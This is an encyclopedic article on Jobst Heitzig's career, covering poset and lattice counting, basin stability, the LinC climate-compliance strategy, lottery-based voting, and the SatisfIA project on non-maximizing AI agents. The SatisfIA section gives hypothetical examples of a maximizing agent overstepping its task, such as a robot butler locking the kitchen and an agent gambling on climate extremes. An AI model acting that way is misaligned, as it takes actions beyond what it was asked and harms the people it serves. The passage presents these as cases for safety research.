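# Jobst Heitzig: from mathematics and climate cooperation to AI safety

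## Training, early posts and career at the Potsdam Institute

Jobst Heitzig is a mathematician who has worked since 2010 at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany. Heitzig also works on AI safety, the field that looks for ways to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Heitzig founded SatisfIA, a project on AI agents that do not maximize anything, and later proposed that AI systems should preserve and increase human power. Climate policy and the design of machines that act among people pose similar mathematical problems, because both involve many parties with conflicting aims, uncertain consequences and very large stakes.

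Some terms from that mathematics come up throughout Heitzig's work. Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. For example, a country that cuts its emissions gains far more if other countries cut theirs too. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, for example by voting. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays 100 euros with a probability of one in four, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 25 euros.

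### Mathematics in Hannover

Most public information about Heitzig's career comes from Heitzig, through a CV and, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *Dr. Jobst Heitzig* (2026) and a staff page. A study record at the end of the doctoral dissertation covers the early years. Heitzig began studying at the University of Hannover in October 1993 and passed the pre-diploma, the intermediate examination of the old German degree, in physics in 1995 and in mathematics in 1996. Heitzig completed the full diploma in mathematics in July 1998, with a thesis on partially ordered monoids and distance functions, and the doctorate in May 2002. The academic lineage on the staff page and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Jobst Heitzig* both list Marcel Erné as Heitzig's adviser.

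The best example of this early work is a problem Heitzig took up with Jürgen Reinhold, that of counting partial orders. Reinhold had completed a doctorate under Erné in 1995, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Marcel Erné*. A partial order is a relation, written x ≤ y, that meets three conditions: every element is ≤ itself; if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z; and two different elements are never each ≤ the other. Unlike the usual ordering of numbers, a partial order can leave two elements incomparable. On a building site, for example, the foundations come before the walls and the walls before the roof, but the roof and the garden path can be built in either order.

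How many such orders exist on a given number of elements? Mathematicians usually count "unlabeled" orders, which means that two orders count as one if they differ only in the names of their elements. Two elements allow two orders, since either one lies below the other or they are incomparable. Three elements allow five:

- a chain of three;
- one element below two incomparable ones;
- one element above two incomparable ones;
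- a chain of two with the third element off to the side;
- three elements with no relations between them.

The numbers climb quickly from there. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) entry *Number of partially ordered sets ("posets") with n unlabeled elements* gives 16 orders for four elements, 63 for five and 318 for six. For ten elements there are more than 2.5 million. Heitzig and Reinhold published the count for fourteen elements in *The number of unlabeled orders on fourteen elements* (2000). It is 1,338,193,159,771, about forty times the count for thirteen. The University of Mississippi's *Enumeration and Properties of Partially Ordered Sets* also credits Lygeros and Zimmermann with the count for fourteen in the same year, and Brinkmann and McKay with the counts for fifteen and sixteen in 2002.

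The hard part of such a count is avoiding duplicates. Fourteen elements can be numbered in more than 87 billion ways, so the same order can appear in a huge number of forms, and a program cannot compare every new order with all the earlier ones. Heitzig and Reinhold used an orderly algorithm, which builds larger orders from smaller ones, one element at a time. It keeps an order only if its numbering is the "canonical" one, so each order is counted only once. *On the number of distributive lattices* (Erné, Heitzig and Reinhold, 2002) gives a rule for choosing this numbering. Each element receives a weight, which is the sum of 2<sup>j</sup> over all elements j directly above it. The list of weights determines the order completely, and the canonical numbering is the one whose list comes first in dictionary order.

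The same approach worked for lattices. A lattice is an order in which any two elements have a least upper bound (the smallest element that lies above both) and a greatest lower bound. The divisors of 12 form a lattice when "≤" means "divides", because any two of them have a least common multiple and a greatest common divisor. Two incomparable elements on their own do not form a lattice, since nothing lies above both. Lattices are much rarer than orders. There is one lattice with two elements, one with three, two with four and five with five, according to *The unlabeled lattices on <=15 nodes*, a set of files that Sam Houston State University generated with the Heitzig–Reinhold algorithm.

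Correct values were known only up to eleven elements before Heitzig and Reinhold extended the count to eighteen in *Counting Finite Lattices* (2002). Other teams later added nineteen and twenty. *Generating modular lattices of up to 30 elements* (2017) describes the basic scheme that such algorithms generally follow, which is to start small, add elements, and keep one representative of each type. Erné and colleagues got much further with distributive lattices, a special class in which the two kinds of bound obey a rule like the one that lets multiplication distribute over addition. They gave the exact numbers for every size below 50 and proved that, for large enough k, the number of distributive lattices with k elements lies between 1.84<sup>k</sup> and 2.39<sup>k</sup>.

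In the dissertation, *Mappings between distance sets or spaces* (2002), Heitzig argued that mathematicians had tied the idea of distance too closely to ordinary numbers. Heitzig kept only two requirements: the distance from a point to itself is zero, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct way. A distance in this sense need not be a number, and it can differ by direction, as when a one-way street makes the drive home longer than the drive out. Heitzig turned the theory into a book, *Distance and topology*, in 2007.

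### Official statistics and banking

Heitzig then left university research for eight years. From 2002 to 2007, Heitzig was a scientific officer at the German National Statistical Office, developing privacy protection methods and training others in statistical software. Statistical offices hold detailed records on people and firms, and a published table or correlation can sometimes reveal an individual record. To address this, Heitzig developed a "jackknife" method, first presented in 2005 and named after a standard statistical technique that recomputes a result with one record left out at a time. A European project later turned the method into free software. *The R Package for Jackknife Confidentiality Protection* (Heitzig, 2009) describes this software as a reference implementation for basic analyses such as frequencies and sums.

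From 2007 to 2009 Heitzig worked as an IT systems analyst at KfW, the German state-owned development bank, on data warehousing, internal consulting and software. Between the mathematics papers of 2002 and a paper on voting that appeared online in 2010, Heitzig's CV lists conference papers, book chapters and the book on distance, but no articles in indexed journals. Heitzig was already interested in voting by 2002, the year of a preprint on social choice when people's preferences are incomplete or cyclic.

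### Basin stability

At PIK, Heitzig joined the department now called Complexity Science, which studies systems made of many interacting parts. Much of the early work there was on methods for analysing data and networks. The clearest example is basin stability, a measure of how well a system withstands large shocks.

Many systems can settle into more than one stable state. The Amazon region may be able to support either rainforest or dry savanna, and a power grid can run in step or fall out of step. The traditional test of such a state is whether, and how fast, the system returns to it after a very small disturbance. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, argued that this test is too local. They pictured a marble on a hilly track in honey. The curvature at the bottom of a dip determines how the marble responds to a nudge,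 but it is a poor guide to how far the marble can be pushed before it rolls into the next dip. That depends on the "basin of attraction", the set of all starting points from which the marble rolls back to the same place. Basin stability is the size of that basin as a share of all the starting states under consideration.

A simple forest model in the paper shows the difference. Forest cover C, a fraction between 0 and 1, changes according to

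dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − xC if C is above a critical threshold, and dC/dt = −xC if it is below.

Here r is the rate at which forest grows and x is the smaller rate at which it dies. Above the threshold, the trees bring enough rain to sustain themselves, and cover settles at 1 − x/r. Below it, the forest disappears. Suppose x/r is 0.2, so a healthy forest covers 80 per cent of the land. If the threshold is 0.3, every starting cover above 0.3 leads back to the healthy forest, and basin stability is 0.7. A drier climate might raise the threshold to 0.6, which cuts basin stability to 0.4. The traditional measure, the response to a small disturbance, depends only on r and x, so it is the same in both cases and could stay the same even as a forest came close to collapse.

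For a system with hundreds of variables nobody can draw the basin, but it is possible to sample it. The recipe has three steps:

1. Choose a region of possible states and draw T starting states from it at random.
2. Simulate the system from each one.
3. Count the number M that return to the desired state. The estimate is M/T.

As in an opinion poll, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/T), where S is the true share and T is the number of draws. With 500 draws, it stays below 0.023 however many variables the system has. The weak point is the first step, because the result depends on the region one draws from. Menck and colleagues repeated their main calculation with other regions and saw no qualitative difference, but they pointed out that basin stability contains no information about which disturbances actually occur.

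They used the method on an old puzzle about networks. Power grids and brains both need their parts to oscillate in step, and the traditional theory implied that randomly wired networks should do this best, but real ones are far more regular. In simulations of 100 linked oscillators, basin stability fell exponentially as the wiring became more random, so regular networks survived large shocks best. They conjectured that real networks are a compromise between the two kinds of stability.

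A year later Menck, Heitzig, Jürgen Kurths and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber studied the design of power grids. The cheapest way to connect a new generator is with a single line, which creates a dead end. The team simulated 1,000 artificial grids of 100 nodes each, disturbed one node at a time, and recorded how often the whole grid returned to synchrony. Nodes next to dead ends had poor stability, even when they had many other connections, because a disturbance tends to spread into the dead end and desynchronise the nodes inside it. In a model of the Northern European grid, adding 27 lines, about 8 per cent of the total, was enough to leave no node with poor stability. In a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, Menck compared the single connections to dead-end streets in a road network. The model left out many details of real generators and lines, and some of the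 added lines might be impossible to build across mountains, so the result is better read as a design principle than as a construction plan. Heitzig also led SWIPO, a project on grid stability funded through the European climate innovation programme Climate-KIC.

### From copan to the working group

From 2013 to 2018 Heitzig was co-speaker of copan (short for "coevolutionary pathways"), a PIK flagship project on how human societies and the natural environment change each other over long periods. Conventional climate models treat human behaviour largely as an input, with emissions following a fixed scenario. The copan researchers wanted models in which societies react to the climate they are changing, and in 2020 Heitzig and Jonathan Donges, as joint first authors, published an open software framework for building them. As part of this work, Heitzig and three colleagues also used deep reinforcement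 learning, an AI method in which a program learns by trial and reward, to search for sustainable management strategies in simple models of the world in 2019.

Heitzig's next post focused on game theory. From 2019 to 2024 Heitzig co-led the FutureLab on Game Theory and Networks of Interacting Agents, which PIK ran jointly with the Mercator Research Institute on Global Commons and Climate Change in Berlin. Since 2025 Heitzig has led a PIK working group that continues part of the FutureLab's research.

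On the page *Behavioural Game Theory and Interacting Agents*, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research describes the group's subject as how humans, institutions and machines make decisions, alone and together, including by rules of thumb. Its members combine theory and algorithm design with computer simulations and behavioural experiments. They study ways to bring about cooperation, how to define agency and responsibility mathematically, and how human learning compares with machine learning, among other topics.

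They are also willing to question expected utility maximization, the standard principle that a rational agent should pick the action with the highest expected value for that agent. The alternatives they study include decisions based on aspirations, which are goals stated as constraints, such as a target value or an acceptable range, and decisions that preserve the agency of others. These ideas are directly relevant to AI, and since 2023 Heitzig has co-organized a series of workshops on social choice for AI ethics and safety, the first at the University of California, Berkeley. The group still cites climate change as a major motivation, because limiting it requires cooperation on an unprecedented scale, and how such cooperation can emerge remains an open question.

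## Earlier research on climate cooperation and voting

Heitzig worked on cooperation for more than a decade before turning to AI. In particular, Heitzig studied countries that promise to cut emissions and then break the promise, and majorities that have no need to compromise. In both cases, Heitzig looked for rules under which purely self-interested countries or voters would still choose to cooperate.

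### Why threats against free-riders fail

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions provides a public good because everyone benefits, including those who contribute nothing. Suppose three countries, X, Y and Z, each gain 1 billion euros from every unit of emissions that any of them cuts. They have agreed to cut 30 units in total, because at that point one more unit would cost 3 billion euros, which is what it is worth to the three of them together. But the country that pays for a unit gets only 1 billion back. If Y cuts 3 units fewer than it promised, it saves up to 9 billion in costs and loses 3 billion in benefits. Y gains up to 6 billion overall, while X and Z lose 3 billion each. This is called free-riding, and if all three countries reason this way, they will cut very little.

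Countries repeatedly choose how much to cut their emissions, and *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game* (Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou, 2011) models this as a repeated game. In each period every country makes this choice, and afterwards all of them can see what the others did. No court can enforce the agreement, but because countries can react to each other's past behaviour, they can threaten a free-rider with consequences.

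Many threats are not credible. Suppose X and Z announce that they will stop cutting emissions if Y cheats. If Y cheats anyway and X and Z carry out the threat, all three countries lose the benefits of cooperation. All three would be better off if X and Z overlooked the cheating and kept cooperating. Y can foresee this, so the threat does not deter it. The same weakness affects "tit for tat", the strategy of cooperating first and then copying whatever the other player did last.

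The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, instead treated a shortfall as a debt with interest. A country that missed its target had to make up 1.3 times the missing amount in the next period. In the example, Y would owe an extra 3.9 units, bringing the three countries' combined cuts to 33.9. That is more than the best total, because the last few units cost more than they are worth to all three countries combined. The countries would therefore have a reason to renegotiate the debt downwards. Worse, a country that never made up its shortfall would face no consequences.

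### How linear compensation works

Heitzig and colleagues combined the two ideas, punishment by others and repayment by the offender, in a strategy they named linear compensation, or LinC. Its main principle is that the total must stay the same. After a shortfall, the countries still aim for 30 units, but they divide them differently. Each country starts with its agreed target, and its obligation in every later period follows from one formula:

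new obligation = target + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall)

A shortfall is the amount by which a country missed its latest obligation. A country that does more than required has a shortfall of zero, so it earns no credit for the excess. The strategy is for each country to meet its current obligation.

Heitzig (2012), in *Game Theory for Climate Coalitions*, a set of lecture slides, gave a small example about three neighbours growing carrots, and its numbers also work for X, Y and Z. Their targets are 9, 9 and 12 units. In the first period Y delivers only 6, so the shortfalls are 0, 3 and 0, and the average is 1. With a factor of 3, the new obligations are:

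- X: 9 + 3 × (0 − 1) = 6
- Y: 9 + 3 × (3 − 1) = 15
- Z: 12 + 3 × (0 − 1) = 9

(The factor on the slides is 2, which would give 7, 13 and 10, but the results printed there fit a factor of 3.) The total is still 30. If everyone complies in the second period, all shortfalls are zero and the obligations return to 9, 9 and 12 in the third.

At 3 billion euros per unit, the 6 extra units cost Y 18 billion, three times the most it could have gained by cheating. X and Z each save 9 billion. The threat is credible because the countries that carry it out profit from doing so. Y cannot talk them out of it, because the total payoff is already as high as it can be, so any deal that is better for Y must be worse for someone else.

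The factor has to be large enough to outweigh the delay, since people usually value money next year less than money today. When all countries benefit equally from emission cuts, a factor above 1/δ is enough, where δ is the present value of one euro in the next period. If that euro is worth 80 cents today, the factor must be above 1.25. Unequal benefits can require a larger factor, but countries can choose one with only rough estimates of costs and benefits at the target.

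### What the proof covers

Heitzig and colleagues proved that no group of countries can gain by departing from LinC as long as the others stick to it. This holds whatever the countries have done before, even if they have cheated many times. They also proved that the countries never have a shared interest in renegotiating.

The first proof begins with a single period of cheating, where the calculation is like the one for Y above. It then moves on to longer runs. Suppose a run of five cheating periods paid off but no shorter run did. By the single-period result, the fifth period of cheating cannot have been worthwhile on its own, so the first four must already have paid off, which contradicts the assumption. Cheating forever needs a separate argument, and the example shows why. Suppose that after its first shortfall Y goes back to cutting 9 units per period and ignores the extra obligations,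 while X and Z follow the rule:

| Period | Obligation of X | Obligation of Y | Obligation of Z | What Y cuts | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 27 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 24 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | −3 | 33 | 0 | 9 | 6 |

X and Z do less and less, and Y loses more and more of the benefits that made the agreement worthwhile. By the fourth period X's obligation is negative, so X may emit more than it would have without any climate policy. The proof assumes that this escalation has no limit, which Heitzig and colleagues called one of their more critical assumptions. If emissions have an upper bound, the threat still works as long as the damage near that bound is prohibitive. Otherwise the result depends on the actual costs and benefits and on how much countries value the future. In the slides, Heitzig wrote that first simulations with published cost estimates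 suggested a version with bounded obligations might still work.

The other assumptions are also demanding. Costs and benefits are assumed to be the same in every period, although in reality greenhouse gases accumulate and clean technology gets cheaper. Heitzig and colleagues argued that these two effects would probably not weaken the strategy if the targets changed over time to match. The model also assumes that an efficient emissions market gives all countries the same cost for the last unit cut, and that every country knows the best total cut and can see what the others have done. It also assumes that the countries have already agreed on who should cut how much, which is a large part of the dispute in real negotiations.

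The strategy is forgiving of honest mistakes because the reaction is proportional to the shortfall. A small error leads to a small correction, and random errors do not build up over time. Earlier studies had mostly relied on harsh punishments that were not scaled to the shortfall.

### Reactions and later work on commitments

Dietz and Zhao (2011), two researchers at Michigan State University, welcomed the strategy in *Paths to climate cooperation*, a commentary invited by the journal. In passages quoted by Silicon Republic, they argued that punishments are necessary but that countries that fear punishment may refuse to join, especially when nobody knows how hard the cuts will be. LinC softens this problem because it judges each country against the others. If X, Y and Z all miss their targets by 3 units, each shortfall equals the average and nobody's obligation changes. Dietz and Zhao added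 that comparison with peers itself strongly influences behaviour. Zhao also liked the leverage LinC offers, telling MSU AgBioResearch that each country's "own abatement helps make other nations abate more".

Heitzig was more cautious about participation and expected LinC to be useful mainly for compliance once countries had joined. For getting countries to join, the slides outline a process in which small coalitions of willing countries set up their own carbon markets, use border taxes to pressure outsiders, and gradually merge.

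A Guardian column, *Can game theory save the UN climate talks*, was more critical. It objected that the theory assumes countries are rational and share the aim of protecting the climate, and that years of climate talks had shown otherwise. Heitzig had already named both assumptions in a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *Penalizing free-riders* (2011), and had added that the model simplifies climate policy considerably. LinC can work even if countries are purely selfish, but they do need to care about the damage from climate change. If Y expected no such damage, higher emissions by X and Z would not hurt it, and Y could ignore an obligation of 33 units. The model rules this case out by assuming that every country benefits from every further cut in emissions.

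Later, Heitzig worked on agreements that countries can make binding. In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023), Heitzig and co-authors noted that most national pledges under the Paris Agreement are unconditional, which lets large polluters free-ride. They proposed that countries instead promise to cut emissions by a certain amount if others cut theirs by a certain amount. The proposal was inspired by a pact among US states to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states have joined. Heitzig's *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) gives the general theory, in which all parties submit such promises at the same time. The stable results are closely tied to the "core", the set of outcomes that no group could improve on by acting separately.

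### Why majorities do not compromise

Heitzig's research on voting deals with groups that must choose one option from several. Suppose 55 per cent of voters favour option A and 45 per cent favour option B, but both sides would be fairly happy with a compromise, C. The table shows how much each side values each option on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Option | Value to the 55 per cent | Value to the 45 per cent | Average over all voters |
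|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 55 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 80 |

C is the best choice for the group as a whole, but majority rule elects A. If the same 55 per cent vote together on every issue, the other 45 per cent never win anything. In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) pointed out that proportional representation does not solve this problem, because a party with 49 per cent of the seats may still be unable to influence a single decision.

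Whether deciding by consensus would work depends on what the group does when consensus fails. If it keeps things as they are, anyone who likes the status quo can block a decision indefinitely. If it takes a majority vote, the 55 per cent have no reason to agree to the compromise, C, because they get 100 from the vote and only 80 from C.

### Chance as a fallback

Heitzig and Forest Simmons had already proposed a solution in *Some chance for consensus*, which appeared online in 2010. They replaced the majority vote with a lottery. In the simplest version, each voter names a compromise and a favourite. If everyone names the same compromise, it wins. Otherwise, the favourite on a randomly drawn ballot wins.

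The lottery gives A a 55 per cent chance and B a 45 per cent chance, so its expected value is 0.55 × 100 + 0.45 × 0 = 55 for A's supporters and 45 for B's. Both sides prefer C, which is worth 80 to each of them, so both have a reason to name it. If they do, nobody draws a ballot, and the threat, as with LinC, is effective without being carried out.

The method gives a larger group more bargaining power, but that group can no longer ignore the smaller one. C has to be worth more than 55 to A's supporters but only more than 45 to B's. If the split were 90 to 10, a compromise would have to be worth more than 90 to the larger group. These thresholds apply to voters who judge a lottery by its expected value. They would be lower for voters who dislike risk and higher for those who like it.

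The weak point is the need for unanimity. Suppose each voter has a 1 per cent chance of refusing C, whether by mistake or out of spite. In a group of 10 people, the compromise succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. With 100 voters this falls to about 37 per cent, and with 1,000 it is practically zero. Some voters may also have good reasons to reject any compromise on offer, and their refusal blocks it for everyone else.

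### Partial agreement

Heitzig and Simmons therefore looked for methods that let some voters agree on a compromise without the rest. They described two in the 2020 preprint, and published the work with Constantino in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2024 as *Fair democratic decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*. One automates bargaining on the voters' behalf over lotteries, which set each option's probability of winning. The other uses conditional commitments, much like the climate proposal.

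An example with three groups shows the purpose of the conditions. Groups 1 and 2 each have 35 per cent of the voters and group 3 has 30 per cent. Each group has its own favourite option, worth 100 to that group and nothing to the others. A compromise, D, is worth 80 to groups 1 and 2 but nothing to group 3. Consensus on D is therefore impossible, so the unanimity method falls back on the lottery.

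Groups 1 and 2 could do better by pooling their chances. If both let their ballots count for D, it wins with a probability of 70 per cent, and the expected value for each rises from 35 to 56. But here the free-rider is back. If group 1 switches to D and group 2 does not, group 2 keeps the 35 per cent chance of getting its own favourite and also gains a 35 per cent chance of D:

| What happens | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
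|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sticks to their favourite | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Only group 1 switches to D | 28 | 63 | 30 |
| Groups 1 and 2 both switch to D | 56 | 56 | 30 |
| Groups 1 and 2 elect D by majority | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Each group would therefore like the other to compromise alone. A conditional commitment removes this temptation. The voters in both groups declare that they approve D if at least 70 per cent of all voters do. If group 2 holds back, the condition fails, group 1's ballots stay with its own favourite, and group 2 gets 35 instead of 56.

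Group 3 keeps its 30 per cent chance throughout. This is the main difference from majority voting, and Heitzig and Simmons argued that no method without an element of chance can match it. Any such method that lets groups 1 and 2 together secure a chance for D also lets them make group 3's votes irrelevant. However, protecting group 3 lowers the average value of the result across all voters, which is about 48 with the conditional commitments and 56 if the majority elects D. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the compromise had the higher average, at 80 compared with 55 for majority rule.

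### Should chance decide elections?

The obvious objection is that chance should not decide elections. Most people would be appalled if an option with 2 per cent support won through a randomly drawn ballot, which would happen in one of every fifty elections on average under a pure lottery.

The lottery is a fallback, and it matters less often when the available compromises are better. It can also be defended as fairer over time. In a hundred votes without any acceptable compromise, a permanent minority of 45 per cent would win about 45 times under the lottery and never under majority rule. Heitzig and Jacobs considered the individual voter's side in *Should we vote in non-deterministic elections?* (2024). A single ballot has a clearer effect in such elections. In a random draw among 1,000 voters, every ballot has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the result, but in a majority vote between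 two options it makes a difference only if the other votes are almost exactly tied.

These replies are more convincing for repeated decisions, such as a club's weekly vote on where to meet, because luck can even out over time. If a country voted once on whether to leave a union of states, fair odds would be little comfort to the losing side. Heitzig and Simmons had decisions like the club's in mind. Their working hypothesis was that many groups might try such a method in everyday situations where people say "let's have a vote", if it has clear advantages. Heitzig is also the main developer of vodle, an app for group decisions, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

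Heitzig still works on voting, most recently with Döring and Brill on *The River Voting Method*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

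## The turn to AI safety and the founding of SatisfIA

Heitzig's group at PIK, the FutureLab, began to work on AI safety in 2023, but Heitzig's interest goes back a little further. The first of Heitzig's posts listed on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use, is a November 2022 question about how to make decisions when one is unsure which model of the world, and which moral view, is right. In September 2023 Heitzig suggested resolving moral uncertainty with randomization, an idea close to the lotteries in the voting research. A call for volunteers to join a new project, SatisfIA, followed on 11 November 2023.

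The volunteers came through AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work part-time on research projects, and SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs newcomers with mentors. The École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Paris was also a partner, and some of its students joined as interns. In spring 2024, about a dozen people were working on the project for a few hours a week. According to SatisfIA's website, the team has about 15 volunteers, including a videogame developer and a student of moral science. Heitzig described the funding as "almost non-existent".

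### Why a powerful agent should not maximize

Designers of AI agents usually start from an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes and that the agent tries to make as large as possible. For a chess program this is easy, since a win can count as 1 and a loss as 0. For an agent with great influence over people's lives, the formula would have to capture human welfare. Heitzig's case against building such an agent has four steps:

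1. Nobody can define welfare precisely enough to put it into a formula. Welfare theorists have tried for centuries and still disagree.
2. A powerful agent that maximizes a formula can bring about a terrible world unless the formula matches welfare almost perfectly.
3. Highly capable AI agents will arrive soon enough, and it is not clear that anyone can stop them from becoming powerful, or even wants to.
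4. Therefore, no powerful AI agent should maximize any objective function at all.

The first step requires only that nobody has a correct formula by the time powerful agents arrive. It does not require that such a formula be impossible, which centuries of disagreement do not prove.

The argument depends more on the second step, which SatisfIA's website supports with Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a hospital that has to shorten its waiting list may hire another doctor if the target is modest, but if only the list's length counts, its best strategy is to turn patients away. The damage a slightly wrong formula would do is harder to estimate and depends on how the formula differs from welfare. The SatisfIA team was still publishing models of such damage in July 2024.

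Heitzig called non-maximizing designs necessary but not sufficient for AI safety. An agent that maximizes nothing can still do a lot of harm if it is powerful and has bad aims, so Heitzig also concluded that no agent, human or artificial, should be able to acquire too much power.

### Goals with limits

A non-maximizing agent does not choose actions by searching for the maximum of an objective function. SatisfIA's agents still need goals, which they receive as aspirations, meaning constraints to meet. In the project call, *SatisfIA*, Heitzig gave the example of a robot butler told to prepare 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, within 10 minutes, for at most $1 worth of resources, with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. A maximizing butler would try to make as much tea as possible, as fast and as cheaply as possible, with the highest possible chance of success.

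The 95 per cent limit matters as much as the others. If the butler had to make success as likely as possible, it would be maximizing again, and might brew several spare cups or lock the kitchen to keep anyone from interfering.

SatisfIA's approach resembles satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s for ending a search once an option is good enough. But a satisficer that needs at least 100 ml of tea would also accept 10,000 litres, so it could meet its goal by becoming a maximizer. Most of SatisfIA's designs therefore count both too much and too little as failures.

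### From learning to planning

The first experiments used reinforcement learning. In *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, a post from October 2023, an intern reported on two months of work under Heitzig's supervision. Q-learning is a standard method in which an agent estimates the reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. The intern changed it so that the agent aimed for a given average reward instead. The method showed promise in a simple test that resembles choosing between slot machines, but it fell short in more complex settings, such as a small grid the agent had to navigate.

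Early in training, the agent's estimates were too low, so it took the most rewarding actions and overshot its target. Sensitivity to such errors is a real drawback of giving up maximization. An agent that aims for exactly 10 points needs accurate estimates to identify which actions are worth 10, whereas an ordinary Q-learner only has to identify the best action and can do so even if all its estimates are too low.

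Heitzig then set learning aside and gave the agent a world model, a formal description of the possible states of a situation, the actions open to each party and the probabilities of their outcomes. This let the team focus on how the agent makes decisions.

### How the basic algorithm works

The simplest aspiration is a target for an expected value. Suppose one action has an expected value of 4 and another has an expected value of 10, and the target is 6. The agent takes the second action with probability

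(6 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 1/3

and the first with probability 2/3. The expected value is then 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 10 = 6.

Most tasks take more than one step, so the agent has to pass its target on from each step to the next. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* explains this with a robot that shops for apples. The robot can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which has a 2/3 chance of getting there before closing time. At the market it can buy three or six apples.

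The robot first works out the lowest and highest expected number of apples that each action still allows. It then sets a target for each action. This is the overall target if the action's range contains it, and otherwise the nearest value in the range. If the household wants 2.5 apples on average, the numbers are:

| Action | Lowest expected number | Highest expected number | Target for this action |
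|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Next, the robot picks one action with a target of at most 2.5 and one with a target of at least 2.5, and mixes them as before. If it picks staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys three apples, so it gets 2.5 apples on average.

Public transport already has a target of 2.5, so the robot can also take it without mixing in anything else. But the robot may arrive too late and come home with nothing, so it has to make up for this on the days when it arrives in time. The target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so the new target at the market lies a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. The robot meets it by buying six apples with a probability of 1/4 and three otherwise. Since it reaches the market in time two times out of three, the average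 is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

The SatisfIA team proved that this procedure meets the target exactly, on average, if the target is within reach at the start and the world model correctly predicts what follows from each action. No real agent has a perfect model of the world, and the proof gives no limit on how far the result can miss the target if the model is wrong.

To find the highest reachable value, the agent has to calculate what a maximizer would do. It uses that value only as an upper limit, but the calculation still includes a working plan for maximizing.

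The guarantee also covers only the average. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a summary of the project's work, gives the example of an agent that can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and wants one in total. If it tosses a coin each day, it gets no apples a quarter of the time and two apples another quarter. The rule in the table avoids this by keeping the target at one for as long as possible, so an agent that buys nothing on the first day will buy one apple on the second.

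An average of 125 ml would not be good enough for the butler, since it could mean an empty cup on half the days and 250 ml on the others. The solution is to count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The expected value is then the probability of success, and the algorithm can aim for 0.95.

### Several criteria at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which Heitzig wrote with three co-authors, extended the method to goals with more than one criterion. The paper's example is an order for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, at no more than 1 euro each. The agent has to track apples, oranges and money, and it never combines them into a single score.

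The reachable results form an interval when there is one criterion and an area when there are two. This area can have a huge number of corners. Dima and colleagues replace the area with a triangle that fits inside it. Each corner of the triangle is the expected result of one policy, a rule for what to do in every state. Three criteria need a shape with four corners, and d criteria need d + 1.

The aspiration is now an area too. In passing it forward, the agent shifts it and, where necessary, shrinks it to keep it within reach. At each step the agent can choose one action freely, then mixes in others that pull the expected result back towards the aspiration. It gives the freely chosen action as high a probability as the aspiration allows. As before, the expected results are guaranteed to fall within the limits if the world model is correct and the aspiration is feasible.

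Dima and colleagues could prove how much computing time most of the algorithm needs, but not how long it takes to find suitable corners. They tested this search in simulations, with 1,000 runs for each number of criteria from one to eight. On average, the search needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts for d criteria, or fewer than 17 for eight. The method may therefore remain practical to compute as goals become more detailed. The simulations did not test whether the agents behaved more safely than maximizers.

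### Why meeting the target is not enough

An agent can meet an average target in a disastrous way. For example, an agent tasked with returning the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level could gamble between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds chosen so that the average meets the target. The basic algorithm tends to avoid such gambles because it keeps each action's target close to the overall target, but it still leaves the agent a lot of choice.

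Heitzig and the team see the freedom to choose among policies as the main advantage of aspirations. Usually only one policy, or very few, will maximize a function, but many will meet a target, so the agent can pick a cautious one. To do so, it needs safety criteria, which are general measures of how risky an action is.

Good criteria turned out to be hard to find. In one of the team's examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. The team tried two simple rules against extreme behaviour:

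| Rule | Apples picked on days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Keep the target near the middle of what is still reachable | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Keep each day's change near zero | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |

Picking two apples every day would have been enough, but under both rules the agent picked the maximum on two days because it looked only one step ahead.

Dima and colleagues discuss criteria that take longer-term effects into account. One of them, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it malfunctioned or tried to cause chaos. In a world without chance, where every choice leads to a different state, disordering potential is the logarithm of the number of different courses of events the agent could bring about. An agent that keeps this number low stays out of positions from which it could do almost anything. Another criterion favours actions close to a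 default policy, for example one learned by watching people do similar tasks.

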